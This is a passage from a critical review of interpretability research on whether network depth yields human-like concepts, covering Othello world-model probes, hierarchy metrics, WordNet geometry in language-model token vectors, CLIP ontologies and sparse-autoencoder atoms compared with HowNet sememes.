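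The evidence for the layer-order reading of the depth hypothesis is mixed. Accuracy rises from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the sixth, but this shows only that the same concepts become easier to read, not that more abstract ones appear. Other results give a rough order. Nanda and colleagues could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy partway through the first layer. The network takes until about the fifth layer to compute the colours, and the units for legal patterns are mostly in the sixth and seventh. The network then has to turn its results back into the 60 words it started with, so abstraction cannot keep rising up to the output.

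The experiments give little support to the network-depth reading, since adding layers did not make the board easier to read from the first layer. A deeper network reaches a better match, but only because it has later layers that improve its representation of the board. The experiments also did not show that deeper networks match more concepts, because the probes tested for the same 64 squares in every network.

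The board can be read from both the one-layer and the four-layer network, but edits changed the moves as expected only in the four-layer network. Among the experiments so far, this is the most direct evidence that depth affects whether a network uses a named concept.

However, the test was almost bound to fail for one-layer networks. The probe reads the output of the only layer, and the only step after that converts activations into scores for moves. Edits at the end of the eight-layer network failed too, which isn't evidence that this network ignores its board. A fairer test would edit the one-layer network between the attention heads and the units that process their output, where a partial board could still influence the result. Until someone does this, the safest conclusion is that a network needs further computation to use a concept it has worked out. Depth provides room for that computation,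 and the similar results for four and eight layers suggest that extra layers matter less once there is enough room.

### Other rules, larger models and new tasks

The relabelled board can also be read from networks trained on variants of Othello. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained eight-layer transformers, some on one game and some on two. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs, and in another it removes trapped discs from the board. Linear probes for mine, yours and empty worked in every game, and better in later layers. In networks that had learned two games with different rules, directions learned from one game could be used to edit the network's internal board for the other almost as well as directions learned from that other game.

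In another experiment, the second game was ordinary Othello with the names of the squares scrambled. The directions for the same fact in the two games were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of about 0.03. After Chawla and colleagues rotated one whole set of directions to fit the other, the cosine rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions given the same treatment. Two sets of concepts can therefore share a structure even when they seem unrelated by the usual measure of parallelism.

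Results for larger language models are harder to interpret. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven models on Othello, including 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on all the random games, every model made an illegal top prediction less than 0.1% of the time. Yuan and Søgaard then tested whether a linear map could convert one model's representations into another's. On random games, maps trained on matched examples produced representations with cosine similarities of 0.74 to 0.93 to those of the target model. They regard this as stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes provided.

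That seems too generous, because the models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games, and their top predictions were illegal between 27% and 38% of the time. Representations can evidently be similar without supporting accurate play, and the similarity may come from something simpler than the board, such as the number of moves played. Yuan and Søgaard did not edit the models' board representations or compare the two descriptions of the board.

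The training games also matter. Li and colleagues trained a second eight-layer network on about 140,000 games by human players, many from championships. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the best nonlinear probes misread 9.4% of squares, compared with 1.7% for the network trained on random games. Vafa and colleagues discovered a further problem, which Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) describe in *From States to Dynamics*. When two different openings lead to the same board, a network trained on championship games may predict a move after one opening but not after the other, so its predictions do not depend only on the board. The network trained on random games did not have this problem. Since both networks have eight layers, depth alone does not guarantee that a network will treat identical boards alike.

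*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) raises a different objection. It takes models that already play legal Othello moves almost perfectly, trains them further on small sets of examples from new tasks, and examines how they generalise. A model that relied on the board should tend to give the same answer for any two lists of moves that lead to the same position. The models did not generalise this way. This is compatible with the editing experiments, because the activations also contain other information, such as the order of the moves, which further training can use. But it means that even when the board matches the activations well and explains much of how the network predicts legal moves, it may be a poor guide to what the network will learn from a new task.

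## Hierarchies of concepts in image, medical and language models

In a hierarchy, some concepts are kinds of others, whereas the facts about an Othello board are all on one level. A network may group the concepts in a hierarchy differently from how people do, and researchers have looked for such differences in networks' outputs and internal representations.

### Comparing a model's confusion with a hierarchy

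In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025) compare a model's uncertainty with a human hierarchy of concepts. They assume that a model tends to confuse classes it has learned to treat as similar. If it groups concepts as people do, it should confuse apples with other fruits more often than with motorcycles.

The method starts with the probabilities that the model gives to its possible outputs, which are usually the most specific concepts in the hierarchy. The value of a more general concept is the total probability of the outputs below it. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph probabilities of 0.5 for "dog", 0.4 for "wolf" and 0.1 for "truck". One level up, these become 0.9 for "canine" and 0.1 for "vehicle", so the prediction is fairly certain at this level even though it is uncertain between "dog" and "wolf".

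The first metric, abstraction match, measures how much of the uncertainty disappears at the higher level. It uses entropy, which is zero when one concept has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out:

H = −Σ v log₂ v

Here v is the value of each concept on a level. In the example, entropy falls from 1.36 bits to 0.47, a reduction of 66%. If the classifier had instead given 0.4 to "truck" and 0.1 to "wolf", entropy would have fallen from the same 1.36 bits to only 0.97, a reduction of 29%. Abstraction match is the average reduction over a set of inputs.

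There are two other metrics:

- Subgraph preference compares two parts of the hierarchy, such as specific and general job titles. It is the share of inputs for which the highest value in the first part exceeds the highest value in the second.
- Concept co-confusion measures how evenly a model divides its probability between two concepts, averaged over inputs. Values of 0.6 and 0.4 score 0.97, while 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.47. A high score for two distant concepts suggests that the model has learned a similarity that is missing from the hierarchy.

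Abstraction match needs a baseline because merging classes can never increase entropy. A classifier that has learned nothing and gives equal probability to each of 100 classes has an entropy of 6.64 bits. If the hierarchy puts the classes into 20 groups of five, the entropy one level up is 4.32 bits, a 35% reduction due only to merging. Shuffling the classes between groups would show how much of a real model's score comes from merging alone.

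### Faults in the model and faults in the hierarchy

Boggust and colleagues first studied ResNet20, a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-100. This dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images has the structure just described, with 100 classes in 20 groups. The classifier was right 67.7% of the time. On images of babies, boys, girls, men and women, 74% of its uncertainty disappeared at the level of "people", well above 35%. It also seemed to have learned the group "trees".

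Most of the classifier's mistakes did not fit the hierarchy so well. In nearly half of its decisions, it was confident about a single class or at least a single group, but these decisions included only 18% of its mistakes. In almost a quarter of its decisions, it spread its probability over at least four separate groups, and these decisions included half of its mistakes.

Some of the mismatches came from the hierarchy itself. CIFAR-100 has exactly five classes in every group, so its designers had to split vehicles into "vehicles 1" and "vehicles 2", on no clear principle. The hierarchy also puts sharks with fish, and whales and dolphins with aquatic mammals. For one image, the classifier's output was split among all three animals, which is reasonable for a model whose only input is blurry pictures. Whether that counts as an error depends on whether the user wants biological or visual categories.

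The second study tested five language models from 2018 and 2019, namely GPT-2 and two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa. The models filled in missing words in sentences about occupations, locations and birthplaces. An existing benchmark compares one specific answer with one general answer, such as "Alberta" and "Canada" for the location of a ski resort. On this benchmark, the models preferred the specific answer in 42–72% of cases. Boggust and colleagues used WordNet to add more answers, and for occupations this gave more than 1,500 concepts on nine levels. With the added answers, the BERT and RoBERTa models preferred a specific answer in 79–100% of cases.

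They conclude that language models strongly prefer specific answers. GPT-2 is an exception, at 52% for occupations and 45% for locations. The metric also takes the most probable word on each side, so the side with more words has more chances to score higher. The same problem affects the finding that the models usually ranked some incorrect occupation or place above every correct answer, however general.

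The hierarchy was more useful for understanding individual mistakes. In one case the correct occupation was "composer" and a model answered "photographer", but all of its probability was on kinds of artist. A language-model researcher who tried the method suggested that a model could give the most specific answer above some level of confidence, which here would be "artist". Other confusions were not between such closely related occupations. For example, models often divided their probability between "lawyer" and "painter".

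The third study examined a dataset, MIMIC-III, instead of a model. The dataset contains hospital notes that medical coders have labelled with codes from ICD-9, an older version of the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. The ICD-9 hierarchy has 21,116 codes and groups on seven levels. Boggust and colleagues counted the codes under each group for 3,372 notes, and four coding experts looked for patterns that didn't fit medical practice. They noticed that the notes had very few codes for pregnancy and childbirth, so a model trained on them might do badly in a maternity clinic. They also found too many codes for "other" or "unspecified" conditions. This is partly a fault of ICD-9, whose successor, ICD-10, introduced more specific codes.

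Abstraction Alignment uses only a model's outputs, so it is easy to apply to almost any model, or even to human labels. But it cannot show whether a hidden layer represents "canine", or at which depth. A classifier might confuse dogs with wolves because they have similar fur, without representing anything that all canines share. The method also has little to measure when a model is confident and correct, because the outputs then contain little uncertainty. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest extracting the relations between concepts from internal representations instead.

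In *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), Massidda and Bacciu had already used an ontology's relations to interpret image classifiers. They labelled both units and directions with concepts from WordNet, allowed more than one concept for each, and used the links between concepts to group related units. Network Dissection, by contrast, gives each unit one label from a plain list. The units in a group were important for tasks involving related concepts, so the ontology's relations helped predict what the units do, which would have been harder with separate labels.

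### WordNet in the geometry of language models

Researchers have asked whether language models represent the relation between a general concept and a specific one geometrically. A language model's last step is to score every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. Each score is the dot product λ · γ, where λ is the model's final representation of the text so far and γ is a fixed vector for the token. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) looked for WordNet's hierarchy in these token vectors.

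They first apply a transformation called whitening:

g = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ − γ̄)

Here γ̄ is the average token vector and Cov(γ) describes how the vectors vary around it. After whitening, the vectors vary equally in all directions. For each concept, Park and colleagues estimate a vector ℓ for which every word in the category has roughly the same score and other words score near zero. For instance, "dog" and "eagle" should have about the same score on the "animal" vector.

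Their main prediction is that a concept's vector is perpendicular to whatever distinguishes a more specific concept from it:

ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0

This is because making a text more likely to continue with an animal shouldn't change the odds between mammals and birds. In two dimensions, "animal" could be (2, 0), "mammal" (2, 1) and "bird" (2, −1). The step from "animal" to "mammal" is then (0, 1), which is perpendicular to (2, 0). By the same reasoning, the difference between "plant" and "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and "bird".

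Park and colleagues tested 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet on Gemma-2B, a language model whose token vectors have 2,048 coordinates. They estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words and tested it on the rest. Words in the category should score 1 and other words 0. The held-out words scored close to 1 on average, and random words close to 0. The cosine between a parent concept's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was also close to zero across the hierarchy. The noun tests gave similar results on LLaMA-3-8B.

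They also calculated how adding a vector to the final representation would change the output. Moving from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.13 on average. It changed the log-odds of reptiles against mammals by only −0.06 on average, but with a standard deviation of 1.22, so particular pairs of words could shift considerably. Because the last step is a simple product, these effects follow directly from the token vectors and don't show how the earlier layers use the hierarchy.

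### Is the geometry a sign of hierarchy?

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the same geometry appears where it should not. They ran Park and colleagues' code on a set of emotions and found that "joy" was roughly perpendicular to "sadness", although opposites should point in opposite directions. Categories of random, unrelated objects showed similar geometry, and so did untrained token vectors.

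Their explanation has two parts. Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. With 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two of them has a standard deviation of only 1/√2048, or about 0.02. Whitening also pushes the token vectors further towards being perpendicular. If they become exactly so, any invented hierarchy satisfies the condition. Take three words whose vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, put them in a meaningless category, and let the category's vector c be their average. For any one of the words, with vector a,

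c · (a − c) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

Park and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They shuffled the vectors between words and found that the condition still held, because a child's words are always among its parent's, as in the example. They then estimated each concept's vector from its own random 70% of words, so that the child's sample was no longer contained in the parent's. The cosine moved to about −0.2 with shuffled vectors but stayed near zero with the real ones. That gap is about nine times the 0.02 expected from chance, so high dimensionality alone does not explain it.

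A right angle between concepts is therefore weak evidence for a hierarchy, but the success on new words is better evidence that Gemma's token vectors reflect WordNet's categories. Park and colleagues also found that sibling concepts such as "mammal" and "bird" had similar vectors, and that this similarity disappeared when they shuffled the words.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, trace the hierarchical structure of concepts in language models to how often words appear near each other in text. They found that words close together in WordNet tend to co-occur more than their individual frequencies would predict, and that this excess shrinks roughly exponentially as the words get farther apart there. In a small tree of organisms, the excess fell by about 70% with each additional step between two words.

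They proved from this pattern alone what the main directions of variation among the word vectors should be. All words have roughly the same value along the first direction. The second separates the largest branches, such as plants and animals, and later ones separate smaller branches, such as birds and fish. They found this order in Gemma-2B and in word2vec, a much simpler method of representing words. They calculated the word2vec vectors directly from the co-occurrence statistics.

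This matters for the depth hypothesis because word2vec vectors don't come from a deep network. If they already reflect WordNet's hierarchy, finding that hierarchy in a language model's token vectors is not evidence that many layers were needed to learn it. A word's token vectors are also the same in every sentence, whereas the model's layers compute what the word means in a particular sentence, and depth may matter more for that.

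Park and colleagues' method works only at the final layer and only for concepts whose members are single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) addresses both limits by proposing a linear map from a specific concept's representation at an earlier layer to the general concept's representation at a later one. The map can also handle names with more than one token, such as "Babe Ruth" as an example of a baseball player.

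### Extracting a hierarchy from a model

A researcher can also start with the model and build a hierarchy from its representations. *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models* does this for CLIP, a model trained to give similar vectors to images and their captions. The procedure has three steps:

1. Give CLIP a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and record its vector.
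2. Merge the closest vectors into a cluster, then merge clusters until only one is left. The average of a cluster's vectors represents the parent concept.
3. Name each parent by finding the closest vector among candidate words from ConceptNet, a database of common knowledge.

To compare the resulting tree with human labels, the researchers used it to classify images from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, starting at the top and moving to the closest branch at each level. A tree from the largest version of CLIP reached 92% accuracy. One from a smaller version, built from bare class names without "a photo of", reached only 46%. This second tree first sorted images by whether they showed a vehicle and then by whether they showed "meat".

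The clustering produces a tree from any set of vectors, even random ones, so a tree alone does not prove that the vectors encode a hierarchy. The candidate names include properties, parts and materials as well as more general classes, so some of the "parents" may be things that classes have in common rather than categories they belong to.

The researchers then tested hierarchies that did not come from CLIP. They took a tree from earlier work, named its branches using either WordNet or GPT-4, and added the names to each class's text, so that "cat" might become "animal, pet, cat". If the names fit CLIP's concepts, the longer text should still match the right images.

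| Version of CLIP | Class names only | With the extracted hierarchy | With names from WordNet | With names from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69% | 67% | 31% | 36% |
| ViT-B/32 | 89% | 85% | 40% | 53% |
| ViT-L/14 | 95% | 92% | 52% | 54% |

The external names reduced accuracy sharply, especially when they were technical terms such as "non-mammalian vertebrate". The paper interprets this as evidence that CLIP's knowledge is inconsistent with parts of these hierarchies, or does not include them. But CLIP learned from captions, which rarely use taxonomic terms, so the unusual wording may have caused much of the drop. CLIP could group frogs and birds sensibly without recognising the biologists' name for the group. Adding irrelevant words of similar length would help to distinguish these explanations.

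### Broad groups and fine classes

The layer-order reading of the depth hypothesis seems to suggest that early layers detect particular kinds of things and later layers combine them into general ones, so that "borzoi" would come before "dog" and "dog" before "animal". *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (Bilal et al., 2017) examined image classifiers trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and found nearly the opposite order. Early layers could separate broad groups of classes quite well, even after little training. Later layers separated individual classes, and took much longer to learn to do so.

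This is compatible with Network Dissection's finding that colour detectors give way to object detectors in later layers, because "abstract" can mean either far from the pixels or covering many kinds of things. "Borzoi" is a very specific concept, but recognising one from any angle takes a lot of processing. Fur-like textures and natural colours may be enough to tell many animals from many machines, even though "animal" is a far more general concept. A later layer can therefore represent concepts that are further from the pixels while making finer distinctions.

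The training task also pushes a classifier in this direction. If the output has to distinguish between breeds of dog, the last layers must preserve or sharpen those differences rather than merge all dogs into one category. A network trained to output only "animal" or "vehicle" might organise its later layers quite differently.

Early separation of broad groups does not prove that the early layers represent the general concept. Separating two groups is also easier than separating 1,000 classes, since random guessing is right half the time with two groups and 0.1% of the time with 1,000 classes. A fair comparison between layers would need to correct for this and test the broad concept on animals that lack the usual colours and textures.

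### Training on coarse labels

In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks on about a million ImageNet images, using between 2 and 64 broad classes instead of the usual 1,000. They kept the architecture, images and training procedure the same.

To create the classes, they took representations of the images from an already trained model, such as CLIP, and found the directions along which these representations varied most. Splitting the images in half along the first direction gave two classes, adding the second gave four, and adding the third gave eight. They trained the new networks from random weights, using only these labels.

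Mehta and Bonner then compared the networks with people and monkeys. They measured how different each pair of images was in the network's representation and in the brain's responses, and calculated how well the two rankings of pairs agreed. They made the same comparison with human judgements of similarity, based on 4.7 million trials in which people picked the odd one out of three pictures.

Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched or exceeded those trained on 1,000 in their agreement with higher visual areas of the brain. They also agreed with human similarity judgements substantially better than the 1,000-class networks did, and better than every other model tested, including CLIP. Training on about 1% of the images with coarse labels gave better agreement with these judgements than training on all of the images with 1,000 classes. The general pattern also held for three more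 modern architectures.

Since CLIP learned from captions that people wrote, its labels may have passed on some human knowledge. Mehta and Bonner therefore made eight classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or manufactured, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. A network trained on these eight classes did as well on the brain data as one trained on 1,000 classes and better on similarity judgements, though it did slightly worse than the network trained with labels from CLIP. Coarse classes alone were not enough, because those based on raw pixels gave worse agreement than an untrained network.

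The coarse network is "more human-like" only in a limited sense. When people compare a gorilla, an engine and a stalk of asparagus, broad categories matter more than fine details, so a network that has learned broad categories has an advantage. The coarse network did better on average in all ten categories examined, including animals and tools. But each object's score depended on its similarity to objects of every kind, so this doesn't show that the network captured finer differences among animals. The network would also be of little use for naming dog breeds without further training.

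These experiments show that the match with human categories can change a great deal while a network's depth stays the same. In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) had already compared many existing image models on the odd-one-out task. They found that differences in architecture, including width and depth, had almost no effect on agreement with people, while the training data and objective had a much larger effect. A model's accuracy on ImageNet also barely predicted its agreement with people (correlation 0.10).

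Within a network, the final layers matched human similarity judgements better than earlier ones, so an image evidently needs some processing before its representation reflects what people find similar. But once networks have enough layers to classify images well, adding more does not seem to bring their categories closer to ours. This is evidence against the network-depth reading for broad similarity, though a test based on similarity judgements cannot measure how many separate concepts each network has learned.

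## Features of language models and the semantic units of HowNet

Most of the tests so far started with human concepts and looked for them in a network. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, instead started by breaking networks' representations into small units without using any labels. They then compared the units from three language models with HowNet, a knowledge base in which experts have divided the meanings of words into basic parts. In principle, this order makes a match more convincing because HowNet's labels cannot influence which units the method finds, although they can still influence which units the researchers select for the comparison.

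### More concepts than dimensions

The units come from sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to deal with superposition, the suspected packing of more concepts into a layer than it has units. A layer could do this by letting the concepts' directions overlap. A layer with two units has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold three concepts at 120 degrees to each other:

a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87)

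If only a is present, the representation is (1, 0). Its scores along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so keeping only the positive scores correctly identifies a. If a and b are present, the representation is (0.5, 0.87), the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the same rule works. But if all three are present, the representation is (0, 0), the same as when none is. Superposition therefore works only if concepts are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

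In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) trained small networks to compress 64 artificial features into 8, 16 or 32 units. Two networks that differed only in their random starting weights combined the same features in different ways, and hardly any unit in one had a close counterpart in the other. Separating the features with sparse autoencoders made the networks match much better when they had 16 or 32 units, but worse when they had 8, perhaps because the two networks had kept different features. A method that labels single units, such as Network Dissection, could therefore give different results for two networks that represent the same concepts.

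A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a representation h as Dz, the weighted sum of a few features described earlier. To choose the weights z, it computes a score for every feature in the dictionary and sets most of the scores to zero:

z = σ(Wh + b)

Training sets W and b, and the function σ determines which scores are kept. ReLU keeps all the positive scores, TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest, and JumpReLU keeps those above a threshold learned for each feature. Hu and colleagues introduced BiJumpReLU, which also keeps strongly negative scores, because a direction is geometrically no more natural than its opposite.

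### Fidelity and stability

Hu and colleagues call their units atoms. They model each representation m as a weighted sum of at most K atoms:

m = Dδ, where δ has at most K non-zero entries

They also require the atoms to be nearly perpendicular, as *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) had already proposed. Otherwise, the same representation could come from two different combinations. In the two-unit example, a + b = −c, so (0.5, 0.87) could mean either "a and b" or "a negative amount of c". Hu and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if

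μ < 1/(2K − 1)

where μ, the coherence, is the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms. In the example, μ is 0.5. This is below the limit of 1 for K = 1 but above the limit of 1/3 for K = 2. If a representation can contain 20 atoms, the limit is 1/39, or about 0.026.

If two different combinations gave the same representation, subtracting one from the other would leave at most 2K atoms whose weighted sum is zero. The other atoms would then have to cancel the one with the largest weight. Each can cancel at most a fraction μ of it, and there are at most 2K − 1 of them, so together they can cancel at most (2K − 1)μ of it. The condition makes (2K − 1)μ less than 1, so they can't cancel it completely, and different combinations must give different representations.

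The cosines depend on the arbitrary coordinates in which the network represents its activations. Bau and colleagues had shown that rotating a layer leaves the network's output unchanged if the next step undoes the rotation. Hu and colleagues extend this argument to any invertible linear map, which can also stretch the space and so change the angles between directions. They therefore measure angles after a rescaling derived from the atoms, much like the whitening that Park and colleagues applied to token vectors.

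They score a set of candidate atoms in two ways. Fidelity is the share of the variation in the representations that the reconstructions capture. Stability is a relaxed version of the coherence condition, because a few overlapping atoms among billions of pairs would break the strict one. It is the largest share q for which

μ_q < 1/(2K_q − 1)

where a share q of the pairs have a cosine of at most μ_q, and a share q of the inputs use at most K_q atoms. A perfect set of atoms scores 100% on both measures. For Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, the results on text from Wikipedia were:

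| Source of the candidate atoms | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, an earlier public set of autoencoders (larger version) | 75.5% | 67.4% |
| ReLU | 75.5% | 85.6% |
| TopK, with 50 active features | 88.7% | 39.3% |
| JumpReLU | 94.9% | 98.4% |
| BiJumpReLU | 97.3% | 99.8% |

The network's own neurons had high fidelity but low stability. BiJumpReLU had the best average on both measures in all eight combinations of model and data, which included two image generators. The comparison with Gemma Scope is somewhat unfair, because Hu and colleagues trained their own autoencoders on the kind of data used in the test and gave them more features.

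An autoencoder can score high on both measures without having found the network's real units. A dictionary that stored each training representation as a separate atom would reconstruct all of them perfectly. Each representation would need only one atom, so K would be 1, and the condition μ < 1 would hold unless two atoms pointed the same way. This lookup table would then count as a perfect set of atoms. This matters for the HowNet comparison because each layer's dictionary had more atoms (at least 143,000) than inputs to learn from (about 123,000).

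An autoencoder can also gain much of its stability just by using fewer features at a time. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of about 0.02. With 50 active features, the limit on the cosine is 1/99, and about 37% of random pairs would fall below it, close to TopK's score of 39%. With 20 active features, the limit is higher and about 78% of random pairs would fall below it. TopK scored 85%, but its fidelity fell from 89% to 80%.

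The same thing complicates the finding that, across 40 combinations of data, model and autoencoder, more stable dictionaries had features with more consistent meanings (a rank correlation of 0.71). Hu and colleagues measured consistency by taking up to ten inputs that activate a feature and finding the largest group with a shared meaning. A feature with only one or two such inputs can easily get a high score, which may favour sparse dictionaries.

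Hu and colleagues also prove that an autoencoder with thresholds can reproduce every representation exactly if its decoder already contains the true atoms and they overlap little enough. The proof does not show that training will find those atoms. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial data built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder all captured about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features. The other three, including JumpReLU, recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. This result does not contradict the theorem, because with so few dimensions the features overlap more than the theorem allows. But it shows that a good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right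 features.

### Sememes

Some linguists believe that the meanings of all words can be built from a limited set of indivisible units called sememes. As Qi, Yang and colleagues (2019) explain in *OpenHowNet*, "man" combines "human", "male" and "adult", while "boy" combines "human", "male" and "child". Zhendong Dong and Qiang Dong designed HowNet in the 1990s, choosing its sememes by analysing thousands of Chinese characters. By 2019, it used 2,187 sememes to describe 229,767 word senses in Chinese and English.

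HowNet also records how the sememes in a definition are related. In an example from *Incorporating Chinese Characters of Words for Lexical Sememe Prediction* (2018), an ironsmith is a "human", modified by "occupation", "metal" and "industrial". "Apple" has four senses (a computer, a phone, a fruit and a tree), each with its own tree of sememes.

Hu and colleagues reduced all this to sets by representing each sememe as the set of English words and phrases that HowNet labels with it. They kept the 2,135 sememes with at least two entries. This discards the relations, so the set for "metal" would include "ironsmith" along with things made of metal, and the set for "day" includes "tuxedo" and "breakfast stall". Words with several senses are also a problem, because a model that reads only the name "apple" has to represent the fruit and the phone in the same way.

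Adding up atoms similarly fails to record the role each one plays. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) point out that "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same plain sum of word vectors. They found that representations in seven language models are close to a structure that also records each word's role. Even a perfect match between atoms and sememe sets would therefore leave out part of what HowNet contains, and perhaps part of what the models represent.

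### From one atom to many

To compare atoms with sememes, Hu and colleagues trained a BiJumpReLU autoencoder on the HowNet entries at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each atom, they recorded which entries activated it. They then measured the overlap with each sememe's set. Precision is the share of the atom's entries that have the sememe, and recall is the share of the sememe's entries that activate the atom. The F1 score combines them:

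F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a sememe has 40 entries and an atom picks out 10 of them with no false positives. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.25, so its F1 is only 0.4. A combination of atoms with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.8 has an F1 of 0.85.

For each sememe, Hu and colleagues found the atom with the highest F1 at any layer. They then built a combination, in which an entry counts as selected if it activates at least one of the atoms. The search started with nothing and kept adding whichever atom raised F1 the most, until no atom helped or the combination had 800 atoms. It considered only atoms with a precision of at least 0.5 for that sememe, and at most 4,000 of them. These are the averages over all the sememes:

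| Model | Best single atom: precision, recall, F1 | Combination: precision, recall, F1 | Atoms in the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.69, 0.23, 0.31 | 0.69, 0.99, 0.81 | 62 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.68, 0.27, 0.35 | 0.71, 0.99, 0.82 | 54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.62, 0.27, 0.34 | 0.67, 0.95, 0.78 | 58 |

Only about 1% of sememes corresponded to a single atom. Most needed more than six atoms, drawn from several layers, and sememes with more entries tended to need more. Hu and colleagues conclude that atoms are finer components of meaning, which combine into the concepts people use.

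However, HowNet combines sememes with "and" (a man is human and male and adult), whereas the search combines atoms with "or". An atom for festivals and an atom for weekdays could together cover much of "day", but festivals and weekdays are kinds of day, not smaller parts of its meaning. The result is closer to a hierarchy, in which "animal" covers dogs, birds and other groups, than to a meaning built from simpler ones.

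### What the search can show

Gemma-2-2B alone has nearly 4 million atoms across its 26 layers, and a search through so many may find a good combination for almost any set of words. To check whether searching across layers inflated the scores, Hu and colleagues compared each combination's F1 with how widely its atoms were spread across the layers. The correlations were 0.025, 0.006 and −0.032 for the three models, and a statistical test confirmed that any real correlation was smaller than 0.1. Spanning more layers therefore did not in itself raise the score.

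This check doesn't rule out overfitting. Every combination, even one that uses only a few layers, came from a search of all the layers. The scores also kept rising as Hu and colleagues increased the maximum number of atoms from 20 to 800, though the gains became small towards the end.

A better control would be to give meaningless labels to random sets of entries and run the same search. Suppose 40 entries are labeled at random, and each activates some atom that only one other entry activates. The search could cover all 40 with 40 such atoms, which would also bring in up to 40 wrong entries. Recall would be 1 and precision at least 0.5, so F1 would be at least 0.67. It is unknown whether enough of these atoms exist, but it is quite possible because every layer has more atoms than entries. Hu and colleagues report no such control, so it is hard to say how much of the average F1 of about 0.8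 reflects meaning.

The number of entries per atom helps to answer this, because a few atoms are unlikely to cover many entries by chance. In Gemma-2-2B, 49 atoms covered nearly all of the 1,076 entries for "district", with a precision of 0.97. That is about 22 entries per atom, which would be practically impossible for a random set. The result for "morning" is less impressive, with 40 atoms for 113 entries. These are selected case studies, and the same ratio for every sememe would be more informative than F1 alone.

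Some of the apparent errors were faults in HowNet. The combination for "district" selected 36 entries without that label, including Panyu and Tongzhou, districts of Guangzhou and Beijing. Hu and colleagues judged that 24 of the 36 clearly should have had the label. For "day", they accepted 45 of 95 extra entries, which would raise precision from 0.88 to 0.94. They also found labels that HowNet should not have given, including those on 4 of the 10 "capital" entries that the combination missed in Gemma-2-9B.

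The atoms could therefore help experts find gaps in an ontology. But the extra entries for "district" also included "protease" and "counterspy", and for "bacteria" Hu and colleagues accepted only 5 of 49. They examined only the entries on which the atoms and HowNet differed. To measure how many labels are missing, raters would also need to judge entries that neither had selected, without knowing which group each entry came from.

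Combining atoms from different layers is also a problem, because the network computes its layers in order and an early layer cannot use an atom from a later one. A combination of atoms from layers 3, 12 and 20 may describe the sememe well without existing as a single concept anywhere in the network. Hu and colleagues did not edit the atoms to test whether the models use these combinations.

### Different dictionaries for the same network

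The number of atoms in each combination may also depend on the size of the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and shape, with two active for every input. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active at a time. Training rewards sparsity, so it favours the nine. "Blue" then corresponds to three features instead of the one in the small dictionary, although the network is the same. Hu and colleagues used a single dictionary size for each model in the HowNet comparison, so they could not tell how many atoms a sememe would need with another size.

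Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of units that cannot be divided further. They tested for completeness using eight autoencoders for GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. They added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones and measured how well the smaller ones reconstructed the activations. Some added features overlapped with existing ones and made reconstruction worse unless the existing ones were removed. Others improved reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 features had one for "make sure", but the dictionary with 768 had nothing similar.

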